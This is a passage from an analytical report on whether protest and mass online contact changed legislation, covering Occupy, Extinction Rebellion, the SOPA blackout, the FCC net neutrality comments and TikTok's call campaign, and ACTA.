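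The best case that Occupy affected legislation is a New York State tax on high earners, which Milkman and her co-authors list among the concessions for which Occupy deserves at least partial credit. The Nation's *Obama Gets Occupied* describes how established progressive groups worked alongside Occupy to pressure Governor Andrew Cuomo, whom they called "Governor 1 Percent". The new tax raised less money than the one it replaced. The list of concessions also includes the defeat of the Stop Online Piracy Act, but a separate and much larger campaign opposed that bill.

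Occupy's networks accomplished more after the camps closed than the Twitter data suggest. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, activists began collecting donations within a day, and within weeks they said they had coordinated more than 50,000 volunteers. Another group raised about $350,000, enough to buy and cancel roughly $7 million of other people's debts. Other activists fought home foreclosures or supported bakery workers trying to unionize.

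The largest later campaign was the Fight for $15, which began demanding a $15 minimum wage about a year after the occupation. The Nation's *Fighting Inequality After Occupy Wall Street* reports that ten states have since passed laws to raise their minimum wage to that level. Milkman and her co-authors say that strikes by fast-food workers benefited from relationships formed through Occupy, though the strikes might have happened anyway.

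Bentele (2021), in *How did inequality gain such prominence on the democratic party agenda?*, argues that Occupy strengthened sympathetic politicians and interest groups within the Democratic Party by making inequality a more prominent and partisan issue, and that they then persuaded the party to adopt policies against inequality. This is plausible, but each additional step between a protest and a policy makes it harder to know how much the protest contributed. Calhoun, in *Occupy Wall Street in perspective*, suggests that Occupy was perhaps "more moment than movement", but adds that moments can be very important to movements.

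### Why so few laws followed

Occupy's supporters slept outdoors for weeks and hundreds were arrested, so weak ties do not seem to have made them unwilling to take risks or make much effort. Some formed strong ties in the park, and one activist said the others had become like family. Weak ties may help explain why so many people drifted away after the evictions, but some had come from other cities and had to go home to find work.

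Occupy's refusal to make formal demands is a better explanation, because a legislator can't vote for a proposal that nobody has made. Activists defended the refusal as a way to attract more people. Michael Ellick, a minister who took part, said choosing one issue would alienate everyone who cared about a different one. Bennett and Segerberg's idea of connective action implies that a loose theme also spreads easily on social media, so recruiting online may have made vagueness more attractive. Online recruiting doesn't require vagueness, though, since MoveOn recruited by email and gave its members very specific tasks.

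The general assembly would have struggled to agree on demands even if most people had wanted them. Anyone could block a proposal, and it took 90% of the vote to override a block, so in a meeting of 400 people, 41 could stop a decision. Activists set up a council of delegates to improve coordination, but it had no power to decide anything, and the police cleared the park eight days after the council's first meeting. Tufekci saw a similar inability to change course at Gezi Park. The protesters at Zuccotti Park met face to face twice a day, so a lack of personal contact can't explain the problem there.

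The evictions hurt recruitment. Cathy O'Neil, who worked on banking reform with Occupy, said that without the park "an average person" no longer had a way to join. Online accounts evidently did not replace the park as a way to join. But the camp had already lasted two months without producing a legislative proposal, and newspapers were still writing about inequality in January. The evictions therefore explain the end of the occupation better than they explain its small effect on legislation.

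Occupy's lack of a route into a party probably mattered at least as much as its lack of demands. Among marchers old enough to have voted in 2008, 57% identified with the Democrats or leaned towards them, and 90% had voted that year. They could have threatened Democratic politicians in primaries, as the Tea Party threatened Republicans, but most core activists distrusted electoral politics. The lack of a route into a party had little to do with how people joined, because a group that recruits online can still campaign for candidates.

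Even a better organised Occupy would have found it hard to get a bill through Congress, because Republicans had controlled the House since January 2011. Conditions were better in New York State, where the Democratic governor was open to pressure from the left and established groups were already asking for a specific tax.

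## Extinction Rebellion in Britain, 2018 onwards

Extinction Rebellion (XR) is a climate movement that asks people to break the law peacefully and in public, usually by blocking roads. It used relatively old-fashioned recruitment methods, though people often describe it as a movement born online because it filled central London with strangers within six months of its launch.

A small group of experienced campaigners, some of them from Occupy, planned XR as a project of an existing network called Rising Up!. They launched it in Parliament Square on 31 October 2018 and demanded that the government tell the truth about climate change, cut the country's carbon emissions to net zero by 2025, and let a citizens' assembly decide how. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group of people who hear evidence and deliberate. Roger Hallam, one of the founders, argued that if enough people blocked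 a capital city, the state would have to choose between mass arrests and negotiation. The plan therefore needed thousands of people to take the kind of risk that, according to Gladwell, requires strong ties.

### From a public talk to a police van

Local groups often began recruiting with a talk in their own towns, "Heading for Extinction and What to Do About It". People who wanted to act could then train in non-violent protest and join an affinity group, a team of about ten who looked after each other. Some risked arrest while others brought food or waited outside the police station.

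Sian Vaughan, a retired head teacher from Pembrokeshire, describes much of this route in an afterword to the report *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020). Vaughan had been on three demonstrations before going to a local talk in late 2018. After the training and a few meetings, Vaughan took a coach to London in April 2019, knowing only a handful of people there, and was arrested twice in two weeks. Back home, Vaughan helped set up a new local group and learned to train others, which is close to what Han means by organising.

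XR had no formal members. Anyone who accepted its principles could act in its name, while national teams planned the big London protests, known as rebellions. XR's groups therefore shared more than most Tea Party chapters did, including a standard talk, standard training and a date to work towards.

Saunders and colleagues surveyed the London rebellions of April and October 2019. They interviewed 303 people in the street and received 232 responses to a longer online questionnaire, about one reply for every seven leaflets they handed out. They gathered court and police data on 213 people charged after the April protests. About 10% of those who replied to the questionnaire had never been on a demonstration before, compared with 5% at two legal climate marches in 2009 and 2010. Half had been on five or fewer, compared with about a third of the earlier marchers.

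The researchers asked what had been the most important way of hearing about the protest:

| Most important source | April 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| Friends or acquaintances | 21.4% | 13.2% |
| Partner or family | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| An organisation | 11.7% | 19.3% |
| Fellow members | 6.4% | 28.1% |

Social media was the most common main source of news in April, but only a third of respondents put it first. By October, fellow members had overtaken it, and 85% of respondents took part in a local group. XR therefore relied less on social media as it grew, because local groups could now pass on the news.

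The table may understate the role of social media. People under 25 were less likely to complete the online questionnaire, and the question was about the protest, not about how people first came across XR. The April survey also took place on the first day, so it missed anyone who joined later, after watching a livestream of the blockades.

An experiment provides better evidence of what XR's own videos added. In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick (2024) randomly assigned 1,441 people to see a short XR video, a BBC clip, a Daily Mail article or an unrelated video, all within 31 hours of the start of the April protests. The XR video clearly increased support for the disruption, the BBC clip increased it slightly, and the article made no difference. Only the XR video made people more dissatisfied with the government's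 record on climate change. It barely changed how likely they thought they were to take part in activism, so a video alone would probably not have brought out enough people to occupy a bridge. XR collected the data and Kenward took part in the rebellion, though Brick was an independent adviser and XR published the data.

The survey is some evidence against the theory that people take risks only alongside friends. A fifth of the protesters had come alone, and only 19% said that anyone had specifically asked them to come. At one court hearing, two defendants in their fifties who had never met watched police footage and realised that they had been sitting next to each other in the road when officers arrested them. Of the 94 defendants whom the researchers saw plead guilty, only two had earlier convictions for protest.

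Extinction Rebellion's protesters risked much less than activists in Mississippi in 1964. Nearly all the charges and most of the penalties were minor. Many of the protesters could also spare the time, since a quarter were self-employed and 18% had retired. Weak ties may be enough for people to accept a night in a police cell, particularly when volunteers are waiting outside with food.

### The April blockades and the net zero law

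On 15 April 2019 activists began blocking Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus, Marble Arch and Parliament Square. The disruption lasted about ten days, and police made 1,148 arrests. On 30 April XR representatives met the environment secretary, Michael Gove, and were disappointed by the meeting. The next day the House of Commons approved a Labour motion declaring an environment and climate emergency. On 2 May the Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, recommended a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made the target law in June.

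XR has a good claim to credit for Parliament's climate emergency motion. *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency*, a BBC report, called such a declaration one of the group's key demands, and Parliament made it within a week of the blockades. In Hansard's *Environment and Climate Change* (2019), one MP thanked the school strikers and the protesters outside Parliament for putting climate change back at the top of the agenda. But the motion did not oblige the government to act. According to edie (2019), Prime Minister Theresa May chose not to order Conservative MPs to oppose it and concentrated on local elections instead. The Scottish and Welsh governments had already declared climate emergencies.

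The net zero law mattered far more, but XR has a weaker claim to credit for it. Ministers announced in April 2018 that they would seek advice on a net zero target (Evans, 2018, *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions*). The UK government formally asked for the advice on 15 October, a week after a major UN report on the dangers of 1.5°C of warming and two weeks before XR's launch. By December, it expected to receive the advice the following spring, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions* (2018). XR therefore cannot have caused the request, and Parliament adopted the committee's target date of 2050 rather than the 2025 date XR wanted.

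The protests may still have made it easier for the government to accept the advice. Nisbett, Spaiser and colleagues (*Climate action or delay*, 2025) classified the arguments that politicians used in parliamentary debates between 2017 and 2022. Moral arguments for climate action became more common during protests. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where one of the researchers works, says the protests helped create a mandate for the net zero law. But arguments for delay also became more common, and the rebellion coincided with Greta Thunberg's visit and the school strikes. The study can't show how much of the change was due to XR.

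*Does protest influence political speech?* (Barrie, Fleming and Rowan, 2023) found a narrower effect. Local climate protests, mainly school strikes, led MPs to say more about the climate online but not in Parliament. The study combined data on these protests with about 2.4 million tweets by MPs and 150,000 records of parliamentary speech. The two studies' findings are compatible, because a study of local protests could easily miss the effect of a London blockade that every MP noticed.

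XR probably deserves much of the credit for the timing of the emergency motion, and perhaps some for how easily the net zero law passed. Its demand for a citizens' assembly, like its demand for a target, was only partly met. Six committees of MPs announced a climate assembly in June 2019, but it could only advise on how to reach net zero by 2050.

### Public concern and XR's own popularity

Kenward and Brick also followed a nationally representative sample of 832 people, though only 442 were still responding a month after the rebellion. The share who had heard of XR rose from 9% before the protests to 50% afterwards. Concern about the environment rose slightly, but no more among people who had learned of XR than among those who had not. In separate YouGov polls, the share naming the environment as one of the country's three most important issues rose from about 17% to 27%. Kenward and Brick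 think the size and timing of this rise point mainly to the rebellion, although a David Attenborough documentary appeared in the same period.

*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022) analyses a larger household survey and finds that people interviewed after the protest were less likely to oppose green policies. Their views on how serious or close the environmental crisis was had not changed, and they were less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly goods. The blockades seem to have made the climate a higher priority for people without persuading many that the problem was worse than they had thought.

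XR itself was unpopular. doc.surf's *Extinction Rebellion* cites a 15 October 2019 YouGov poll of 3,482 adults, taken during the second rebellion, in which 54% opposed XR's disruption of roads and public transport and 36% supported it. Dislike of the protesters does not seem to have turned people against the cause. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov surveys before, during and after protests by XR and a newer group, Just Stop Oil, in April 2022, and found no loss of support for climate policy. Preliminary results in Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* suggest much the same about news reports of more recent protests.

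### Smaller protests and tougher laws

XR did not repeat the mass arrests of 2019. The pandemic stopped large gatherings in the spring of 2020, and later rebellions were smaller. The Conversation's *Extinction Rebellion says we quit*, by a writer with 20 years' experience of movements like XR, points out that they rarely last more than a few years.

In *WE QUIT*, a statement published on New Year's Eve 2022, Extinction Rebellion UK acknowledged that emissions were still rising and announced a temporary move away from public disruption as a main tactic. In 2023 it would put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks", and it wanted 100,000 people outside Parliament from 21 April. Organisers estimated that about 60,000 came on the busiest day. That was a large crowd for a climate protest, but the government could wait for it to disperse.

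The law had also changed. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 allowed courts to imprison people for deliberately blocking a road, and the Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to objects or each other. *Where Are the Climate Protests?* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the human rights organisation Liberty blames these acts and newer measures for a "chilling effect" on climate protest. This is plausible, since XR had recruited people with no criminal record when the usual penalty was light. But XR's numbers had fallen before either act passed, and the 2023 act became law four months after XR changed tactics, so at most the prospect of it contributed to that decision.

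Legal cases can outlast the tactics that led to them. In 2022 activists broke windows at the London offices of Rupert Murdoch's News UK. The trial of five of them was due to begin in June 2025, but the court had no room and postponed it by 17 months, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *News UK window-breakers trial postponed* (2025). A jury cleared all five of conspiracy on 25 November 2026.

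By then XR was smaller but still active. In September 2026 supporters from around the country marched through London with saucepans and a giant casserole to demand that the government publish in full a security assessment of the collapse of nature that it had released only with parts blacked out. Extinction Rebellion UK praised the turnout but gave no figure in *Extinction Rebellion protesters take to the streets* (2026). On 5 December XR and Pull The Plug, a campaign for AI regulation, led hundreds of people on a march to Downing Street, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

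### Committed activists and their MPs

In the 2019 surveys, 69% of XR's activists had contacted a politician in the past year, and more than a third belonged to a political party. Among the climate marchers of 2009 and 2010, 80% had contacted a politician, so XR's activists were somewhat less likely to do so, though far more willing to be arrested. Many had decided that writing to politicians was useless. One defendant told the court that signing petitions, writing to an MP and giving up a career in marketing had had no effect.

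The movement did little to turn these separate letters into regular contact. In 2020 it asked MPs to support a specific climate bill, which never became law, but its strategy was to make the government negotiate by disrupting the capital. An arrest shows a protester's commitment, but an MP may learn very little from it about their own voters. The police arrested 1,076 different people in April 2019, an average of fewer than two for each of Britain's 650 constituencies. They were concentrated in places such as Stroud and Totnes, and about a third of the defendants whose addresses the researchers could find came from the West Country. MPs there might have noticed them, but most MPs would have had no reason to.

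XR also gave up most of its influence over elections. It called itself "beyond politics" and endorsed nobody in the December 2019 general election. Only two of the activists who answered the survey had voted Conservative in 2017, and the Conservatives remained in government until 2024. Tea Party members could threaten to cost Republican politicians the votes of their own supporters, but Conservative MPs had few such votes to lose by ignoring XR.

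XR's local groups could have visited their MPs every month, and the talks and training would have given them people to send. Because the groups mostly prepared for protests in London, XR's record does not show whether face-to-face recruitment could have produced that kind of pressure. Some local groups have since paid more attention to Parliament. In its August 2026 newsletter, XR Bristol (2026) told readers that MPs would debate the security assessment on 3 September, eleven days before the march with the saucepans.

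## Mass online contact over SOPA, net neutrality and TikTok

Extinction Rebellion asked thousands of people to risk arrest, while a popular website can ask millions to do something much easier, such as phoning a lawmaker, without first recruiting them to a group. Campaigners tried this in three American disputes over technology, with different results. In January 2012 Congress shelved two copyright bills within two days of such an appeal. In 2017 a federal agency repealed its rules for internet providers after receiving more than 22 million comments about them, most of which were fake. In March 2024 TikTok told its users to phone Congress about a bill that could ban the app, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that afternoon.

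### The blackout of 18 January 2012

The House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and a similar Senate bill, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films, music and goods. They would have let courts order American search engines, advertisers and payment companies to cut off these sites. Early versions would also have made internet providers block the sites' addresses. Critics said the bills would censor legitimate sites and make the internet less secure. The film and music industries and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills. Weeks before the protest, they still seemed likely to pass quietly with support from both parties, according to MPR News' *Online companies win piracy fight* (2012).

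On 18 January the English Wikipedia replaced its articles for 24 hours with a black page that began "Imagine a World Without Free Knowledge". American readers could use the page to find contact details for their members of Congress. Reddit and thousands of smaller sites also went dark. Google kept its search engine running but put a link to a petition on its home page.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia blackout affirms overwhelming support for free and open Internet* (2012) reports that 162 million people worldwide saw the blackout page and more than 8 million American readers looked up their representatives. *SOPA protest by the numbers* (Lee, 2012) reports 7 million signatures on Google's petition.

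Techdirt's *8 Million People Looked Up Their Elected Officials' Contact Info* (2012) cautioned that nobody yet knew how many people had called. One of the few specific counts came from the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, a liberal group, which told Lee that more than 30,000 Craigslist users had called through its website. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) put the total at several million phone calls and emails. If three million people each emailed their representative, the average House office would have received about 6,900 emails, more than five weeks' worth at the 2020 rate.

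The news organisation ProPublica kept a public list of where members of Congress stood, which changed sharply in a day:

| Position on the bills | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

The number opposed or leaning that way rose by 111, while the number of supporters fell by 15. ProPublica found nobody who announced support that day, so at most 15 of the 111 had been supporters. Nearly all the others had no known position before. Nguyen, the journalist who built the list, explains that politicians do not need to take a position on a minor issue before a vote, and that SOPA was "most certainly a niche issue". The blackout therefore turned far more uncommitted members than supporters against the bills. This fits Bergan's expectation that contact has the most effect when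 lawmakers have heard little about an issue.

The list was only a rough guide to how members would have voted. ProPublica relied partly on readers to report what their representatives had said, and it had no "leaning no" category until the day of the protest. It still classed Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland as a supporter because he remained a co-sponsor, though he had said he would not vote for PIPA as written.

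At least 19 senators declared their opposition on the day, including seven former co-sponsors, according to Lee. The majority leader, Harry Reid, needed 60 of the 100 senators to advance the bill, so 41 could stop it. On 20 January Reid postponed the test vote planned for the following Tuesday "in light of recent events" (Abrams, 2012, *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill*). According to eCampus News' *After protest, Congress puts off internet piracy bill* (2012), he was unlikely to have found the 60 votes. Lamar Smith, the Republican who had introduced SOPA, delayed work on the House bill the same day, and neither bill came to a final vote.

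Some opponents also protested in person. NY Tech Meetup, a local group that held monthly events for people in the technology industry, called a protest outside the Manhattan offices of New York's two senators, both co-sponsors of PIPA, and close to a thousand people came. The protest may have impressed those two senators, but it can't explain why members of Congress from all over the country announced their opposition that day.

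### Company lobbying and earlier organising

Michael O'Leary of the Motion Picture Association of America said the outcry "was driven mostly by Google", and Good Morning America carried an opponent's reply. Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012) described the popular revolt as real but argued that people were overlooking the technology industry's "bareknuckled" lobbying. Slate reported that Google, Facebook, eBay and others had paid for a full-page advertisement in the New York Times.

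Lobbying alone does not explain the timing well. The companies had opposed the bills publicly since at least November, yet only two co-sponsors had withdrawn before 18 January, one of them the day before. At least six more withdrew during the blackout. But the companies did much more than lobby. Google's home page was one of the main ways people heard about the bills, so the public's influence that day cannot be separated from the companies' influence.

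Users also pressured companies. On 21 December the House Judiciary Committee published a list of businesses that supported SOPA. The next day a Reddit user noticed that it included Go Daddy, which registers website addresses, and announced a plan to move 51 addresses elsewhere. Other users joined the boycott, and Go Daddy dropped its support for the bill within a day. Video-game fans put similar pressure on game companies. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that helped plan the protest, told Channel Daily News that in many cases the technology companies "were dragged along by their communities". Feld had an interest in crediting activists, but the Go Daddy case supports his claim.

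Wikipedia's volunteer editors decided to close the site, and more than 2,000 of them took part in the discussion. They fit the definition of an online-first community well, since most dealt with each other only on the site. They reached a decision and carried it out on a set date, which the Occupy assemblies had struggled to do face to face a few months earlier. But the 8 million people who looked up their representatives were readers, and most had probably never edited an article.

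Benkler and colleagues tried to find out who had shaped the debate before the blackout. They collected 9,757 news stories, blog posts and web pages about the bills and an earlier version, published between September 2010 and January 2012. They counted how often the sites linked to each other, treating a link as a sign that one writer had found another worth citing. Techdirt, a technology news site, received the most links, 337. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, received 315, Reddit 281 and Wikipedia 275, compared with 78 for The New York Times.

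For more than a year, only a few specialists took part in the debate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation publicised a letter from 87 internet engineers, and Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, began a petition that collected over 300,000 signatures. On the right, the consultant Patrick Ruffini launched a campaign called Don't Censor the Net and worked with Demand Progress. When supporters of the bills claimed that piracy cost the economy $58 billion a year, a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute rebutted the figure in detail, and larger sites shared the article. Larger groups and companies joined from mid-November. The public joined only in the final week, when about a third of all the stories in the study appeared.

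Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon blocked the original bill in November 2010 and put a hold on PIPA in May 2011. Without these delays, Congress might have passed a law before most people had heard of the issue. Earlier appeals also let the organisers test their methods. On 16 November 2011 sites covered their logos with black "censored" banners, and the blogging service Tumblr connected users directly to their representatives. The protest did not stop the bill, and a month later the House committee began to amend SOPA and rejected several changes that critics wanted. The same method worked in January 2012, when far larger sites took part and a Senate vote was days away.

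Link counts measure attention rather than influence on Congress. The study also left out Facebook, Twitter, private email and meetings, where much of the planning took place. Channel Daily News describes an email list of more than 100 activists who agreed on tactics and wording, including staff of Public Knowledge, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A critic's account of the protest on the copyright blog Copyhype draws attention to a $300,000 grant to Fight for the Future, which built much of the technology for the blackout. The appeal therefore depended on paid staff who knew the details of the bills and the dates of the votes, though it seemed spontaneous to most of its audience.

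The bills were also in some trouble before the blackout. In the week before it, PIPA's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, offered to delay the provision on blocking addresses. On 14 January the White House replied to online petitions with more than 50,000 signatures, saying it would not support the bills as written, which made it easier for Democrats to oppose them. Leahy might have saved a weaker bill if nothing else had happened. Most plausibly, earlier organising kept the bills from passing and gave critics a clear argument, while the blackout turned a likely compromise into a defeat.

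The defeat has lasted, but a narrower proposal has followed. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, whom Common Dreams (2011) listed among PIPA's opponents, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites.

### Net neutrality: two consultations and a repeal

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites or charging them for faster delivery. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has mostly decided whether to require this. The president appoints its five commissioners, and no more than three can come from one party. The president's party usually has the majority.

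In January 2014 a court struck down most of the FCC's net neutrality rules. That May its Democratic chairman, Tom Wheeler, proposed replacements that might have let providers charge websites for faster delivery. Activists camped outside the FCC's headquarters. On 1 June the comedian John Oliver asked television viewers to send the agency comments, and its comment system struggled with the traffic. On 10 September many websites displayed the spinning symbol of a slow connection, next to links for contacting officials. The FCC received nearly four million comments. In November President Obama called for the strongest possible rules, and in February 2015 the commission adopted them by three votes to two, with the Democrats in favour.

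The same three Democrats had held the majority when Wheeler made the weaker proposal, so party control alone can't explain why the final rules were stronger. The comments probably contributed, along with Obama's statement and the technology companies that wanted strong rules, but nobody can say how much each mattered. As a candidate in 2007, Obama had promised to protect net neutrality, so the campaign was asking his administration for something it already favoured.

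In January 2017 President Trump made Ajit Pai chairman of the FCC. Pai, a Republican commissioner who had voted against the net neutrality rules, proposed to repeal them, and Oliver again told viewers to comment. On 12 July tens of thousands of websites and organisations took part in a day of action, though the largest companies mostly posted banners or statements and kept their services running. This time the FCC received more than 22 million comments. On 14 December it voted three to two to repeal the rules, again along party lines.

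Agencies have to consider public comments, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) points out, but they don't have to do what most commenters ask. A comment is supposed to give the agency a fact or an argument, and a million copies of "keep net neutrality" contain one argument. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, but not because most commenters opposed it.

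The count was also useless as a measure of opinion. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign against net neutrality that produced more than 8.5 million of them, or about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million in favor of net neutrality, and investigators could not find the source of another 1.6 million on that side. By these figures, about 9.3 million of the fake comments supported net neutrality, slightly more than opposed it, and only about four million of all the comments were genuine.

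BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes a subcontractor for the broadband industry that said its online advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to let it submit comments in their names, when none of them had agreed. The company had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier comment campaign. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had known directly about the fraud, but said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three other firms agreed to pay more than $4.4 million.

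According to internal documents, the industry wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Pai had opposed the rules even before they were adopted, so the fake comments probably did not change his vote. They may have done more to weaken opponents of repeal, who could no longer point to the large number of comments as proof of what the public wanted. Fortune (2017) reported before the vote that the FCC had refused to cooperate with New York's investigation. It also described an analysis by the data scientist Jeff Kao, who estimated that more than a million comments in favour of repeal were probably fake. Kao found that almost all the comments people seemed to have written individually supported the existing rules.

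Opponents of the repeal also protested in person. On 7 December 2017, a week before the vote, organisers counted several hundred protests around the country, many outside Verizon shops. Verizon, a large internet provider, had once employed Pai as a lawyer. A website helped people find or plan a protest near them, as the Tea Party's had in 2009. The protests were partly aimed at Congress, but Congress had no vote on the repeal in December, and the three Republican commissioners approved it.

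The campaign then turned to the Senate. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each chamber can cancel a recent regulation if the president agrees. In May 2018 senators voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal. Every Democrat voted in favour, but only three of the 50 Republicans who took part did. In the House, which Republicans controlled, Democrats needed 218 signatures to force a vote and collected about 180. Even if the House had passed the measure, President Trump could have vetoed it.

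The Senate vote is better evidence of political pressure than the comments are, because people were contacting officials they could vote out. The vote still mostly followed party lines, although polls found that many Republican voters also wanted to keep the rules. Few of those voters were likely to choose a senator based on internet regulation, and callers could not easily convince Republican senators that they would.

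Later changes depended mainly on elections and courts. In April 2024 the FCC, which again had a Democratic majority, restored the rules by three votes to two. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that federal law did not allow the agency to regulate broadband in this way. Six months earlier the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so the number of people who had written to the FCC was irrelevant. State rules survived in states such as California, where campaigners had won a net neutrality law in 2018.

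### TikTok's call button

On 5 March 2024 members of both parties introduced a House bill to make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sell the app. If it refused, American app stores would have to remove TikTok. Supporters argued that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw.

Two days later, on the morning of the committee vote, TikTok showed some users a message urging them to "stop a TikTok shutdown". A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which investigates the Chinese Communist Party's activities, quotes a journalist's description of the screen. Its only button was "Call Now", and users who didn't want to call had to close and reopen the app. Those who pressed the button entered their postcode and received their representative's phone number.

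Some offices told Semafor that they had received as many as 50 calls, far fewer than during the SOPA blackout but more than the target of 22 that was enough to affect votes in Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment. This time, though, the office of Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa said most of its callers "sounded like they were in middle school", according to McCullough (2024), *TikTok users call Iowa Congress members after app warns of congressional ban*. Other staff dismissed callers as pranksters or as people who spent all day on the app, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*, and one caller threatened suicide.

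The calls also gave the bill's supporters a new argument. They had warned that a company under Chinese control could influence Americans through their phones, and that morning TikTok had sent a political message to an unknown number of them. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024), the committee's Republican and Democratic leaders called the message "a blatant pressure campaign". They objected in particular that it described the bill as a ban when ByteDance could avoid one by selling the app.

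Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) attributed the highly unusual 50–0 vote to members' anger about the calls. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the bill already had sponsors in both parties and the committee had held a classified briefing on TikTok the same day. The calls may have made the vote unanimous, but the bill would probably have passed without them. A week later the full House approved it 352–65, and President Biden signed a revised version in April.

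TikTok's users eventually had some political value, though not because of the phone calls. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, opposed the 2024 bill and later credited TikTok with helping him win young voters. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump, as president, repeatedly delayed enforcing it. A year later ByteDance handed the American business to a new company in which it kept a stake of less than 20%.

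### Why the results differed

Stopping a bill is easier than passing one, which helped the campaign against SOPA. The bill's supporters needed 60 senators, a majority in the House and the president's signature, and its opponents could stop it by blocking any one of these. After the FCC repealed net neutrality, supporters of the rules had to pass a measure to restore them, and they failed despite winning the Senate vote. But TikTok's users were also asking Congress to stop a bill, so this advantage can't explain why they failed where the SOPA blackout succeeded.

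Both SOPA and the TikTok bill began with support from leading members of both parties. The important difference was probably how many lawmakers had already made up their minds. Most members of Congress had no known position on SOPA, and those who heard from angry constituents could oppose it with little political risk. Conservative and liberal groups both opposed it, so members could do so without siding with the other party. TikTok had been debated in Washington for years, and Congress had already banned it from most federal devices in 2022. Many members saw the TikTok bill as a matter of national security, and a few dozen calls from teenagers were unlikely to change their views.

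The two FCC decisions are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because the agency and the campaign's methods stayed much the same while the party in charge changed. The 2017 consultation drew more than five times as many comments as the 2014 one and had the opposite result. The genuine comments in 2017 alone roughly equalled the 2014 total. Voters can't remove a commissioner, so a comment creates political pressure only if it worries the president or Congress. The president was already sympathetic in 2014, but by the 2017 consultation a new president had appointed a chairman who wanted to repeal the rules, and Republican lawmakers mostly supported him.

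Lawmakers also had different reasons to believe that the people contacting them were concerned constituents. In every case a website had prompted them, and Google had as clear an interest in SOPA as TikTok had in its own survival. But in 2012 the same request came from thousands of sites, including Wikipedia, which was run by a charity and sold no advertising. Wikipedia's editors gave up their own site for a day. That sacrifice was evidence of their concern, even though each phone call took only a minute or two. TikTok's message came from one company, which gave up little to send it, and reached many people too young to vote. In the FCC's case, nobody could tell most of the genuine senders from the invented ones without an investigation.

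An online-first community can copy some of the tactics that worked against SOPA, such as following a little-known bill early, finding allies in both parties and saving its largest appeal until just before a vote. But most online groups could not easily reach as large an audience. Wikipedia's editors could reach 162 million people because they worked on one of the world's most popular websites, while most groups would have to persuade somebody else to show their message. Tech Policy Press observes that the American internet has never had another day like 18 January 2012, even after Edward Snowden revealed mass government surveillance in 2013.

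## European campaigns against ACTA and Chat Control

Less than six months after the SOPA blackout, the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty against counterfeit goods and online piracy. The EU and its member states had negotiated it with ten other countries, including the United States and Japan. According to *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (Melvin, 2012), supporters wanted common international standards to protect the producers of films, medicines, fashion goods and other products. Opponents feared that the treaty would limit internet freedom.

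By early February 2012, the EU and 22 of its member states had signed ACTA, according to the Japanese trade agency JETRO (2012). Thousands of people had already protested in Poland, whose government then suspended ratification. Demonstrations followed in many other European cities. The Benton Institute's *European Parliament rejects ACTA* describes thousands of citizens demonstrating, emailing members of the European Parliament and phoning their offices, and a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world.

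The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and had led the negotiations, tried to delay the vote. In April it referred the treaty to the EU's highest court. EurActiv's *EU Parliament Rejects Anti-Piracy Treaty* reports that the trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, tried to dissuade MEPs from voting before the court gave its opinion. Business groups also asked them not to rush. But five parliamentary committees opposed ACTA, according to Jasserand's *European Parliament* (2012). The trade committee voted against it by 19 to 12. On 4 July the full Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. MEPs had never before used their Lisbon Treaty power to reject a trade agreement.

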